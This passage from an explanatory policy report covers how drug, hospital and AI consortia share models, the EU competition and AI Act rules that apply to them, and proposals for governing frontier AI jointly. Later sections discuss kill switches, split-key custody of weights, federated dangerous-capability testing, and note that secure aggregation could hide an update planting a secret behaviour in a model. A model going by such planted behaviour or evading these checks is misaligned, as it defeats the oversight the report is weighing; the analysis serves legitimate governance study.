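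The broker also can't hide which tests the companies choose, so every member learns what the group considers worth predicting. Members' employees still meet, since FAITE's chair works for Amgen and its vice-chair for AstraZeneca. If somebody reveals a pricing plan at a meeting, EU regulators can presume that every company that heard it used it, unless the company clearly objected or reported it. The Commission advises companies to keep to an agenda, record objections in the minutes and consider bringing a competition lawyer.

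A broker or platform operator can also be liable. Under the Commission's guidelines, a third party that passes on sensitive information can be liable if it intended to help competitors collude and either knew of their conduct or could have foreseen it and accepted the risk. A law firm has strong reasons to avoid this liability, but it also depends on the companies for its fee.

FAITE calls itself "pre-competitive", a common label for research that companies consider too early to compete over. Regulators look at what the companies exchange and how that affects the market, whatever the companies call the project. The account of the broker's work comes from the broker itself and gives no figures on the models' accuracy. A broker also doesn't address the second concern, because the five members can still keep other companies out.

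### When a closed group shuts others out

The best European precedent is Insurance Link, a shared database run by the trade association Insurance Ireland that held important data on the Irish motor insurance market. The companies that used it accounted for 98% of the market. In 2021 the European Commission took the preliminary view that the association had "arbitrarily delayed, or in practice denied, access" to some competitors, which made it harder for new insurers to enter (Law Society of Ireland's *Commission wants views on insurance pledges*).

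The association settled the case in 2022 without a fine. It promised to open the system to companies that weren't members, to apply fair criteria, and to have an independent officer handle applications within a set time (EU Reporter). It also agreed to base fees on cost and use.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a closed group of this kind becomes a problem when the information is strategically important, the group covers a large share of the market, and competitors outside it lack access. The same test could apply to a joint model, even though its members never pool their records.

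AISB would probably pass today. Its joint model beat every public model that Apheris tested, but outsiders can start from the same public version of OpenFold3, and Isomorphic Labs has built a competing system on its own. The case against AISB would be stronger if most large drug companies joined, because each new member could improve the model and leave fewer outside companies with enough data to build a competing one.

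A joint fraud model would worry regulators sooner. Criminals already move to other banks when one bank tightens its checks. If a country's biggest banks trained a model together and kept it to themselves, criminals would have more reason to move to the small banks outside the group. The small banks would also have too few fraud cases to build a good model alone.

Members still need a return on their data. If outsiders got the same model for free, a company would have less reason to contribute its archive or pay to prepare it. EU law allows a shared database to charge outsiders a fair fee or require them to contribute data, and regulators take account of the time companies need to recover an investment. But the Commission may withdraw the research exemption if members refuse, without good reason, to license their results to others.

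A consortium of drug companies could argue for keeping its model from outsiders, because an outsider with a copy could attack it to find out which compounds the members have tested. That argument is stronger against publishing the weights than against admitting a new member on the same terms as the rest. Requiring every new member to contribute data would exclude many university laboratories and small biotechs, which have no archive to offer, so a fair system would need to let them pay a fee instead.

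OpenBind avoids the problem by producing new data for everyone. Its first release, in May 2026, included X-ray images of 699 compounds attached to a protein from the virus EV-A71, and binding strength measurements for 601 of them (University of Oxford's *OpenBind releases first open dataset and AI model for drug discovery*). It also included a model trained for that protein. The British government supports the project with £8 million, and both companies and universities take part. Anyone can use the results without contributing data, and companies don't have to reveal secrets.

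The drawback is scale. AISB's five companies trained on about 29 times as many structures as OpenBind's first release contains, and that release covers only one protein. Diamond Light Source reports that OpenBind made 800 measurements in seven months. If each measurement counts as one structure, OpenBind would need nearly 15 years at that pace to match AISB's total. It plans to add many more proteins and larger sets of compounds.

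Open data also help members of closed consortia. AbbVie can train on both OpenBind's results and its own archive, while a university has only OpenBind's results. But AISB's model started from Columbia's public OpenFold3, and Columbia researchers also take part in OpenBind, so members of closed consortia have reason to want such projects to continue.

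## How do institutions share public-interest models?

AISB and OpenBind started from OpenFold3, which a consortium of universities and companies builds and then gives away. OpenFold3 is a public-interest model, meaning its makers built it mainly for public benefit, with some public and non-profit support. Members of such projects usually contribute money, computing time and staff instead of private records, so they can publish the result. Once everyone has the model, members have little reason to argue about access or leaving. But they find it harder to pay for the work, control its quality and take responsibility for misuse.

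### Why drug companies pay for a free model

AlQuraishi co-founded OpenFold in 2021 to rebuild AlphaFold2, because Google DeepMind had published that model without its training code. Drug companies began funding the work the next year. According to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*, in return they vote on research priorities and get each model before OpenFold releases it to everyone. They also wanted to avoid depending on Google. Google DeepMind grants outsiders access to AlphaFold3's weights at its "sole discretion" and only for non-commercial work, while its sister company Isomorphic Labs has full commercial rights.

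OpenFold3 had used about $17 million of computing by the end of 2025, most of it to prepare training data. Understanding AI suggests splitting this 37 ways, which gives about $460,000 each, less than half of what a drug company paid on average for MELLODDY. Many sources donated the computing, so the $460,000 is a rough average, not a membership fee.

A company could pay nothing and wait for the OpenFold Consortium to release its model, but some evidently prefer to join. The consortium published the model's weights, code and training data in March 2026, and in June it announced eleven new members, including the Japanese drug company Daiichi Sankyo. Having a vote may be part of the attraction. The consortium had named antibodies as a priority for 2026, and one new member, Absci, designs antibodies. But the announcements don't list companies that left or chose to wait, so they don't show how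 much free-riding harms the project.

OpenFold belongs to the Open Molecular Software Foundation (OMSF), an American non-profit. According to *The Open Force Field Initiative*, scientists created the foundation partly because companies find it difficult to pay small sums to university groups. OMSF's *Building open source ecosystems in molecular sciences through collaboration and technology* (2022) describes how the foundation works. Each project has its own charter and membership agreement, and most have a governing board that decides on development, hiring and money. The foundation legally represents each project, looks after its code and took a 10% fee in 2022. It also requires every project to use an open licence, so OpenFold's members can vote on what to build next but can't vote to keep it for themselves unless they leave the foundation.

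The foundation also arranges contracts and insurance for its projects, according to OMSF's *What We Do*. It's unclear how OpenFold's members divide any liability that the insurance doesn't cover. A company that leaves would lose its vote and early access but could keep using every model, like anyone else.

### One Swiss computer, four European ones

Apertus is a publicly funded language model from two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre, CSCS. They first released it in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. On 24 July 2026, CSCS (2026) announced version 1.5, which also handles images and audio. Anyone may use or change Apertus, including for profit.

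Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich, one of the project's leaders, says Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". Its users so far include the canton of Ticino, which translates sensitive documents with it, and a Basel news outlet that runs it on its own computers. Public AI offers Apertus to users outside Switzerland, and its *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) says to expect Apertus 2 in "months, not years". Public AI said at the launch that benchmark results would follow, so the first claims of improvement came without published scores.

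OpenEuroLLM has 20 partners in nine countries and aims to cover all the EU's official languages. Charles University in Prague coordinates it, and Silo AI, a Finnish laboratory that the American chipmaker AMD bought, co-leads it. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *OpenEuroLLM* puts the budget at €37.4 million. The EU provides €20.65 million, according to the Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform.

OpenEuroLLM spent much of its first year on groundwork. Its *First year progress and next steps* (2026) reports that the partners built a shared catalogue of training data, so that each supercomputer centre didn't have to collect its own, and trained small models to find the best mixture of languages. They had secured time on four European supercomputers but needed more for the final models.

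*OELLM's Deliverables*, published by OpenEuroLLM, lists 31 July 2026 as the date for the project's first models and January 2028 for the final ones. It's unclear whether the partners met the first date. By May 2026 OpenEuroLLM had posted 20 models online, but the ones visible looked like experiments, including some adaptations of another laboratory's model.

Apertus has had two full releases while OpenEuroLLM has been preparing for its first. The comparison is rough, because the projects began at different times. But Apertus's three institutions are in one country and one of them runs the computer, so they need fewer approvals than OpenEuroLLM's 20 partners, who must apply for time on other people's machines. In return, OpenEuroLLM's partners have data and evaluation tools that work on four systems, so they aren't tied to any one centre.

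Other European groups are building similar models. The University of Edinburgh belongs to a separate consortium that has released EuroLLM-22B, which covers the EU's 24 official languages. The overlap looks wasteful, but open release reduces the waste by letting each group reuse the others' work. OpenEuroLLM and EuroLLM have jointly produced artificial training text for languages that have too little text of their own.

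### Training on other people's machines

A project can also borrow computers from many owners. In late 2024 Prime Intellect, an American start-up, trained INTELLECT-1, a language model with ten billion parameters, on machines from 30 contributors. Up to 14 groups of eight processors, spread over three continents, worked at once. Each group trained on its own for about 40 minutes, and then the groups averaged their results, much as hospitals do in federated learning.

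Contributors could join or drop out while training continued. MELLODDY's masks ruled that out, but INTELLECT-1 used public text and didn't need them.

Prime Intellect published the model under the Apache 2.0 licence, which Apertus also uses. Contributors therefore have the same rights as people who lent nothing, and none of them owns a share. This avoids the need to measure contributions, but contributors get only the model and credit in return. They also had no vote on the training data, which Prime Intellect chose.

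### What open release changes

| | OpenFold | OpenEuroLLM | Apertus | INTELLECT-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Funding members vote on priorities | 20 partners under a university coordinator | The three Swiss institutions | Prime Intellect |
| Who gets the model | Members first, then everyone | Everyone, under the plan | Everyone | Everyone |
| Who probably answers for it | The host foundation | Charles University | One or more of the Swiss institutions | Prime Intellect |
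| What a member loses by leaving | Its vote and early access | Probably its part of the grant | Its say in the next version | Nothing |

Members can easily leave any of the four projects, but they cannot take back their contributions once outsiders have downloaded the weights. This matters more when they contributed patients' records than when they contributed money or public text.

Open projects struggle for funding because nobody has to pay for them. *5 Takeaways From The Boston Open Science & Innovation Forum* (Dogum, 2026) reports that many fade when their original developers run out of money and take ordinary industry jobs. OpenFold says that keeping models open at this scale needs continuing investment.

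Anyone can check OpenFold3 by retraining it from the published data, which outsiders can't do with AISB's model. Openness also lets anyone publish a worse version, and the consortium can't recall a faulty one. Unusually, OpenFold's drug companies can test its models on private structures and report problems. OMSF noted in 2022 that companies will tell it things they won't tell each other.

Misuse is the hardest of the three to control. Public AI could block an abusive user of its own Apertus service, but nobody can block someone who runs the downloaded weights on their own hardware. A licence can forbid dangerous uses and give the makers grounds to sue, but it doesn't stop anyone willing to ignore it.

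### Who is the provider?

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model. If organisations develop a model for a consortium and the consortium puts it on the market, the provider is usually the consortium's coordinator, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The provider might instead be the consortium itself, and the Commission wants regulators to decide case by case. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission follows them when enforcing the act, and it has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

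Data protection law can hold every responsible member liable, but the AI Act usually singles out one, which then needs a contract with the others to recover its costs.

For OpenEuroLLM, that member would probably be Charles University. Offering a model free in a public repository can count as putting it on the market, as long as it happens in the course of a commercial activity. The university might argue that a research release doesn't qualify. If it does, the duties depend partly on how much computing went into training, which engineers often estimate as

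$$\text{compute} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{training tokens}$$

The factor of six covers two operations per parameter for the forward pass and four to calculate how to change the parameter. The Commission generally treats a language model trained with more than $10^{23}$ operations as general-purpose. Above $10^{25}$, it presumes that the model carries "systemic risk", which brings stricter duties.

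OpenEuroLLM's experimental models have 2 billion parameters and were trained on 4 trillion tokens. This took about $5 \times 10^{22}$ floating-point operations, which is below the thresholds for both general-purpose and systemic-risk models. Training its planned 8-billion-parameter model on the same amount of text would take $1.9 \times 10^{23}$ operations. Charles University would then be responsible for a general-purpose model with training compute about 50 times below the systemic-risk threshold.

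Open release would exempt the university from some paperwork, such as technical documentation for regulators. The university would still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The partners chose and prepared much of that data, so the university would have to rely on their records, though the catalogue should help.

The exemption applies only if the consortium doesn't charge for the model. The Commission counts a licence that is free for universities but not for companies as charging, and a research-only licence doesn't qualify either. Optional paid services are allowed. A consortium that funds an open language model by charging commercial users for it would lose part of its legal relief. This doesn't affect OpenFold, because a model that only predicts molecular structures is too narrow to count as general-purpose.

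A larger project may lose the exemption altogether. In June 2026 the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, to build an open model at the "forefront of global AI capabilities" (European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026)). The competition required at least 400 billion parameters. A model of that size would cross the systemic-risk threshold after training on about 4 trillion tokens if it used every parameter for every token, or about 17 trillion if it were a mixture of experts that used a quarter of its parameters at a time. Domyn would usually be the provider, and it would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model would cross the threshold, even if training wasn't finished.

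The Commission would then be supervising a model it had selected. The winner also gets up to 2.5% of the EU's shared supercomputing capacity for a year, according to EuroHPC JU (2026), the partnership that runs those machines. The Commission has a reason to want the project to succeed, which could make it a more lenient regulator or a more anxious one.

### An open base with private layers

A federated consortium can fine-tune a public-interest model that other institutions have built and released openly. Its members train the model jointly on their sensitive data, while each keeps its records on its own systems. The consortium decides whether to publish the result.

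Drug discovery has both a closed version of OpenFold3, from AISB, and a public one, from OpenBind. Novo Nordisk and Bayer each also planned to adapt the model to their own data. The OpenFold Consortium's *OpenFold Expands AI for Biological Modeling Mission with Two New Members* calls OpenFold and AISB "distinct and complementary". Apheris and Johnson & Johnson have joined both groups.

Suppose hospitals A, B and C did the same with Apertus, using their patients' letters. The Swiss institutions would control the base model, and the hospitals would control their own version. If A left, B and C could start again from the public base model, as AISB could.

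Privacy risks would limit the choice between closed and shared results. Fine-tuned language models can repeat parts of their training text, as the tests on Enron's emails showed. The hospitals would need strong evidence that their version revealed nothing about patients before they could publish it. The more sensitive the data, the more likely the top layer is to stay closed.

Responsibility would also be uneven. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider only if the change is significant, which usually means the modification used more than a third of the original model's computing. For a model with 8 billion parameters, that is at least 700 billion tokens of extra training. Artificialy, which fine-tuned Apertus for Ticino (EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*), would hardly come close by training on a canton's translations,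 and neither would three hospitals training on letters.

The hospitals would probably escape the act's duties for general-purpose models, even though they had added the most sensitive data. The threshold is based on computing, which is a reasonable guide to how much a model's abilities have changed but not to whether it has memorised a patient's diagnosis. Data protection and medical device law would still apply to the hospitals.

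Layers also go out of date at different speeds. Ticino's translator was fine-tuned from the first release of Apertus, so it won't gain the improvements in version 1.5 until somebody repeats the fine-tuning. That is a modest job for one firm, but a federated group would have to bring all its members back for another run, so it might stay on an old base model for years.

Most of the evidence for the full design comes from AISB, because the American cancer centres adapting MedGemma have published no results. Nobody appears to have shown yet that several institutions can improve a public-interest language model this way.

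### Public money, private gains

Taxpayers help pay for the base model, and companies may keep what they build on it. OpenFold3 was trained on more than 300,000 publicly available structures, and a US national laboratory helped build it. OMSF's other projects also rely on public money. *The Open Molecular Software Foundation (OMSF) and the Growing Role* (Čondić-Jurkić, Alibay and colleagues) reports that a federal health agency paid 80% of research costs at OpenADMET, which builds models of drug safety.

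The objection is weaker for AISB than it first appears, because its companies also paid for the experiments behind their own structures, and determining a single difficult structure can take months or years. Without an open base model, they might have paid a commercial supplier, and universities would not have had OpenFold3. Taxpayers got the model they funded, though not the improved version.

Still, companies that use a public model have to give little back. A licence can require them to share their improvements on the same terms, but only if they distribute the model, so a drug company that used its version internally would not have to share anything. Funders could ask for less. Companies might report how the base model performs on their private data, as some OpenFold members already do informally, or publish their fine-tuned weights after several years, when the weights have lost most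 of their commercial value. Companies would probably accept reporting more readily, because old weights might still reveal which compounds they had tested.

### Who has a seat

OpenFold gives votes to organisations that fund it. That makes the model useful to drug companies. Patients also have an interest in better drugs, but they might prioritise different diseases. OMSF wrote in 2022 that its community should include every contributor, "not just those who contribute financially", and planned to give outstanding contributors a formal role. The plan covered scientists and programmers but not patients.

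Apertus has a published charter of values and a steering committee that includes professors (EPFL's *Apertus*). Its users in Ticino also have some indirect say, because the cantonal government has to answer to voters if it relies on a poor translation tool. Customers of a bank, or patients whose hospital joins a federated layer, have no similar way to influence the model unless the members create one.

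OpenEuroLLM promises a report on strategic advice and community feedback, due on 31 January 2028, the same day as the final models. The partners may listen to feedback earlier, but a report delivered that day can't change which languages or texts the models were trained on. In a federated layer, patients would need to be involved even earlier, when the hospitals decide which records to use.

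## Which of these arrangements could govern a frontier model?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Most of the drug companies' rules would fail for such a model, because they give every member a copy to keep. Joint testing on private data and some of the checks that members place on an operator would transfer more easily. Researchers have proposed that governments build a frontier model together under different rules, but no group of governments appears to have adopted their plans.

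### Computing, danger and rivalry

Drug companies federate because each has too little data. Frontier developers want more data too, but they are also limited by computing power, which federated learning doesn't supply. AISB's five companies used 80 processors for about a month to fine-tune OpenFold3. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 newer Nvidia processors, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026). That many processors could do all of AISB's calculations in about 35 minutes, even if they were no faster than AISB's.

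The gap is similar if we count operations. Each of AISB's processors can do about $10^{15}$ operations a second, so a month of training used at most

$$80 \times 10^{15} \times (2.6 \times 10^{6}\ \text{seconds}) \approx 2 \times 10^{23}$$

operations. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, put the largest run it knew of in 2025, for xAI's Grok 4, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$, or 2,500 times as many. It estimates that frontier runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The comparison is a little unfair, since AISB only adapted a model that Columbia had already trained. But members that only adapt a model have no control over how somebody else made it.

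A frontier consortium would therefore depend heavily on whoever owned the machines. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, the processor AISB used, and Anthropic probably had more than a million. A hospital could bring valuable records to a project with one of these companies and still have little say in it, much like a biotech in TuneLab. Spreading the training across members' own computers would be difficult because AISB's 2 GB updates were already too big to send after every training step, and a model with a trillion parameters would produce updates about a thousand times as large.

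A stolen frontier model might also help someone attack a power grid or make a weapon, and the victims would mostly be people outside the consortium. By contrast, a stolen toxicity model might help a rival drug company, and a company that relies on a bad prediction mainly wastes its own chemists' time.

Developers also compete more directly than drug companies. AISB's members sell drugs and use the joint model as a tool, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell the models themselves, and many customers could switch between them. In Tsoy and Konstantinov's analysis of data sharing between competitors, that puts $\gamma$, the similarity of the products, close to 1, so a developer with a clear lead would usually lose by sharing data.

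### Copies, exits, vetoes and damages

Suppose nine countries built a frontier model and each kept a full copy, as AISB's companies do. If each country had a 2% chance per year of having its copy stolen, the chance of at least one theft would be $1 - 0.98^9$, or about 17% a year. Thieves would also look for the worst-protected copy, and nobody can recall stolen weights. Members could instead use the model through a service run by one operator. This is closer to TuneLab, where biotechs run Lilly's models in a supplier's cloud.

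An exit right like AISB's would also undo joint control. A company that skips AISB's next project keeps the models it helped to train, and the others lose little. A country that left a frontier project with a copy of the model could train away its safeguards or use it to start a rival project, however its former partners voted. FlexOlmo's removable parts wouldn't prevent this, because they let a departing owner withdraw its data but don't make it return the model.

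Vetoes suit decisions to release a model better than decisions to stop one. If one country delays a release, the others lose time and perhaps some money. But if someone discovers that a model is helping criminals break into hospitals, waiting for nine governments to agree to stop it could be disastrous, and unanimity is hard to reach even on routine decisions. A frontier project could require wide agreement to start or release a model but let any one member stop it. MELLODDY worked this way by accident, since any company could halt a run by disconnecting.

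Letting any member shut the model down also carries risks. If each of nine members had a 5% chance per year of doing so by mistake, or to win a concession, there would be at least one such shutdown in 37% of years. That may be tolerable for a research system, but a hospital that relied on the model every day would want a backup.

Members can divide the cost of an accident among themselves, but their contract doesn't bind the victims. A €500,000 cap on what one member owes another wouldn't limit the claim of a city that had lost its water supply. Regulators can fine the organisation that counts as the model's provider under the EU's AI Act, but a fine doesn't compensate the victims. An organisation that governments set up by treaty might be harder to sue than a company, because international organisations usually have immunity from national courts. For victims to be paid, the founding treaty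 would have to waive that immunity or set up a compensation fund.

Secure aggregation is another poor fit, because it would hide an update designed to plant a secret behaviour in the model. Drug companies accepted that risk because each cared mostly about its own predictions. Members of a frontier project would want to inspect one another's contributions, so MELLODDY's rule that three companies review every code change would serve them better than its masking of updates.

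### A CERN or an Intelsat

Many proposals for a joint project take CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, as their model. Each member country has one vote on CERN's governing council. According to Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words*, each country appoints a scientific and a political delegate to the council, and a treaty commits members to fund CERN for the long term.

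*Building CERN for AI*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, applies the CERN model to AI. The first members would be EU and other EEA countries, plus trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. They would keep final control and take advice from two independent expert boards, one on the project's mission and one on scaling and deployment. Members could have different levels of access, which would protect sensitive technology as the group grew. The proposed legal form is an EU Joint Undertaking, which Europe already uses for its shared supercomputers and for the successor to the drug research programme that funded MELLODDY.

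The think tank's earlier report, International Center for Future Generations' *CERN for AI*, put the budget at €30–35 billion over three years, at least 1,600 times MELLODDY's. The think tank also estimated that matching the leading companies by 2026 would take about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 units (Centre for Future Generations' *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*). Each unit contains two processors, so together they would have roughly the computing power of a million H100s, about what Epoch AI thinks Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

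A different precedent is Intelsat, which governments founded in the 1960s to build and own a global satellite communications system. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, a report from the research group Forethought, presents it as a neglected alternative to CERN and the Manhattan Project, because people will probably use artificial general intelligence (AGI) mainly for commerce, not science or war. The report doesn't claim that Intelsat is clearly the better model, but the philosopher William MacAskill prefers it and worked out the details in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can.

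| | CERN for AI | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | EU and EEA countries, with partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada | The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany |
| Votes | Member countries have final control | In proportion to investment, with 52% for the United States |
| Who builds the model | The centre's own staff | One or more contracted companies |
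| Training outside the project | Companies may continue | Members ban frontier training without the project's approval |
| Benefits | The centre shares them among its members | Investors share profits, and cooperating non-members get a share too |

In MacAskill's plan, the eight founders other than the United States would together hold 15%, less than 2% each. Countries that agreed not to train frontier models would share 10%. The other 23% would be for sale to countries, companies and individuals, but only countries could vote.

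Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as which company builds the model, what values it follows and when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders. With nine founders, any four could block a release, even if they held only 7.5% of the equity. They could not pass a decision without the United States, because all the other members together would hold at most 48%.

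The founders' test could become an important check on the United States. If companies bought the whole 23% and the votes attached to it lapsed, the United States would have about 68% of the remaining votes and could pass the two-thirds test alone, but it would still need the support of five other founders.

Forethought sees the narrow list of shared decisions as the plan's main strength because it leaves the United States to run the project day to day. AISB similarly reduces conflict by letting members settle most matters themselves. The money is also easier to divide than in a data consortium. Members of Intelsat for AGI would mostly contribute cash, chips and services, so they could work out their shares without Shapley values.

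### Splitting the key

MacAskill wants to prevent the United States from simply taking the finished model, since half of the data centres would be on American soil. If it proves technically feasible, he proposes encrypting the weights and giving each founder a part, so that the founders could unlock the model only if two-thirds of them agreed.

The mathematics for splitting a key is old. Adi Shamir, a cryptographer, published the standard method in 1979. Suppose three countries want any two of them to be able to unlock a model, and the key is the number 7. They draw a line that starts at 7 and has a random slope, say 3:

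$$f(x) = 7 + 3x$$

The first country gets $f(1) = 10$, the second $f(2) = 13$ and the third $f(3) = 16$. Any two of these points determine the line, so two countries can trace it back to $f(0) = 7$. One point is consistent with every possible starting value, so a single country learns nothing about the 7. To require six of nine countries, the scheme would use a curve with five random coefficients instead of a line with one. Real systems also use very large numbers that wrap around, like the hours on a clock.

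This protects the stored weights well, because a thief would have to steal both the encrypted file and six countries' parts. But a computer has to hold the weights in readable form to run the model, and whoever controls the computer then may be able to copy them. The United States would be running the model in its own data centres at the time when MacAskill fears it might take over. Sealed hardware like that in Swift's trial would make copying harder, but the founders would have to trust the chip's maker, which would probably be American.

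MacAskill's other safeguard is a set of kill switches in the data centres that the leaders of every founding country could use. They protect against someone who keeps the model running without permission, but they work only while the data centre's host leaves them connected.

A stricter design would never put the whole model in one place. Each country would hold some of the model's layers, and every piece of text would pass through all of them. If the layers were in Washington, London and Tokyo, the signal would need at least 0.13 seconds to travel the loop, which would limit each conversation to about seven words or word-pieces a second. That would be acceptable in a chat but slow for AI agents that write long programs, and training the model this way would be much harder still.

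Departures also cause problems when the key is split. If four of the nine founders left or refused to cooperate, the other five could not unlock the model. If only one left, the rest would need to encrypt the weights again with a new key and destroy the old files, because its part of the old key would still work on those. MacAskill's draft treaty doesn't appear to have a withdrawal clause, so it's unclear whether a founder that quit would have to destroy its part of the key.

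### Would a joint project make AI safer?

Supporters think the alternatives are worse. A government that built AGI in secret might gain power over everyone else, and competing companies couldn't slow down without falling behind. MacAskill argues that a coalition of democracies could get far enough ahead to pause for a few months at the most dangerous point, and that each member would insist on checks on the others. He thinks most of the benefit comes from giving the project a monopoly on AGI while keeping its leading country from becoming a dictatorship.

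European supporters make a more modest argument about scale. In CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026), Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens argue that spreading investment in computing across the continent is not enough, and that Europe needs one centre that brings talent and machines together. The record of public models partly supports them, since the three Swiss institutions behind Apertus have moved faster than OpenEuroLLM's 20 partners.

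The strongest objection to a joint international project is that its monopoly on frontier training would be the hardest part to achieve. MacAskill's draft treaty would require members to get approval for any training run above $10^{27}$ operations, and to accept checks that the model can't automate much of AI research. Governments that could agree on and enforce such a limit would gain much of the safety without a joint project, and without the limit, the project would be one more competitor in the race. Some critics therefore consider a CERN for AI a distraction, and want a treaty with a few clear prohibitions first, followed by an inspectorate like the one for nuclear material.

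A joint project could also speed up the technology it is meant to control. MacAskill wants it to fund training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as companies would otherwise attempt, and accepts that AGI would then arrive sooner in exchange for more control over when to stop. He expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the founders split that in proportion to their planned equity, the United States would pay $520 billion and the other eight about $19 billion each, with the rest coming from later investors. Intelsat provides only some of the evidence a parliament would want before voting for that, because a satellite, unlike a model, can't be copied and stolen.

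The consortia's record on timing is bad news for supporters. The American cancer network was still writing its bylaws after its members had started adapting a model. If frontier training runs keep growing fivefold a year, the largest would be 25 times bigger after two years of treaty negotiations. A sudden crisis might make governments move faster, and MacAskill wrote his plan partly so that it would be ready if that happened.

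Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher sympathetic to the idea, says that a CERN for AI has a low "policy readiness level" (Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*). He thinks the biggest obstacle is the lack of a detailed plan that fits the interests of companies and countries. MacAskill's plan is more detailed than most, but he calls it a work in progress, expects many of the specifics to be wrong and says he doesn't currently plan to pursue it further. He also worries that the project would concentrate power more and make worse decisions than well-regulated companies would.

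### Testing without sharing the test

Institutions can cooperate on testing a frontier model without building it. The five companies in AISB scored the consortium's own model on private structures that never left their computers, and Apheris says each company can now check new versions against its own benchmarks before using them.

Government institutes could do the same with questions they can't publish. Suppose five institutes each have 200 questions on how to make dangerous pathogens. Publishing them would help criminals, and developers could train their models on the answers. In a federated test, the institutes would agree on how to score an answer, ask the same version of the model their questions, and share only the scores.

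More questions give a more precise result. If the model answers 10% of one institute's questions correctly, chance could easily move that figure by about four points either way. With all 1,000 questions, the margin falls to about two points.

But an average can hide a dangerous ability. If the model scores 5% at four institutes and 60% at the fifth, the average is only 16%, even though the fifth institute has found that the model knows a great deal about one kind of weapon. The institutes should report the highest score as well as the average, and the fifth should be able to raise an alarm without a vote.

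In AISB's tests, the model goes to the companies because they own the data. But a frontier developer will rarely hand over its weights, so the institutes would have to send their questions to the developer's computers, where its staff could record them. Sealed hardware could hide the questions from the developer and the weights from the institutes. The institutes would also need proof that they had tested the version customers use.

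No laboratory or government institute appears to have published results from several organisations testing a frontier model on their private questions in this way. The drug companies' tests are good evidence that the method works between rivals, but all five companies wanted an accurate score because they planned to use the model. A frontier developer may prefer a flattering score, so outsiders would have to run the test.

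### Catching misuse across companies

Like banks, frontier developers also see only the attempts at misuse on their own services, and someone whose account one company closes can open another at a competitor. Pooling logs would help, but the logs contain customers' private conversations, so companies have good reason not to share them.

A federated detector would suit this task in some ways. Serious misuse is rare, so one company may have only a few dozen confirmed cases of, say, people seeking help with a nerve agent. In the hospital studies, gains were largest where each member had little data and all worked on the same problem. The companies could train a small detector together and run it beside their own different models, without having to reveal anything about their main products.

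However, companies may label cases differently, as banks and radiologists did, and masks give weak protection in a group of only three or four companies. The finished detector might also memorise parts of customers' conversations, and an attacker who stole it could use it to practise evading detection. The detector would recognise a type of request, but company B wouldn't learn from it that company A had just banned the person making the request. A would have to send B a warning, as the Norwegian banks plan to do, and both would need to know that the law allowed it.

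No large developer appears to have announced such a detector. A trial could start with old cases that the companies already agree on, to test whether the joint detector beats each company's own before anyone connects it to live traffic.

### The Paris Call

The nearest thing to a common agreement on frontier models is the Paris Call, which French President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November 2026. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists its first signatories as six countries, four civil society groups and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The declaration stayed open to new signatories, and Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits Sakana AI, one of the original companies.

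The signatories promise a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, and a public collection of testing tools and results. They will publish only findings that aren't sensitive, so the collection won't include the kind of secret test questions that federated testing could protect. Developers also promise to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and to build in ways to shut down models within their control, including during training.

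The phrase "within their control" excludes any model whose weights people have already downloaded. Domyn, one of the signatories, leads the EUROPA consortium, which plans to release its model openly. Domyn could shut down its own copy but not anybody else's. The signatories acknowledge the risk that people will strip out a model's safeguards, but say that efforts to address it must preserve the benefits of open models.

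Governments recognise that the law should make clear who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders, but they don't say who that should be. The signatories support faster reporting of serious incidents between companies and governments, but they have agreed only to explore whether a mechanism for cooperation would help.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Paris Call sets no common risk limits and that the United States, China, Google and Meta haven't signed it. The French safety group CeSIA says it lacks enforcement power. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the talks, so the American government has at least heard the proposals.

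The contracts behind the drug and hospital consortia give members stronger reasons to comply than the Paris Call does. Kuo and colleagues' interviewees described penalties for members that break the agreement, and AISB withholds the model from companies that don't help train it. A developer that ignored the Paris Call would lose some goodwill but keep its model. Governments could strengthen the incentive by selling computing time only to companies that pass an agreed set of tests, or by buying AI services only from them. Neither would require a treaty or a jointly owned model.
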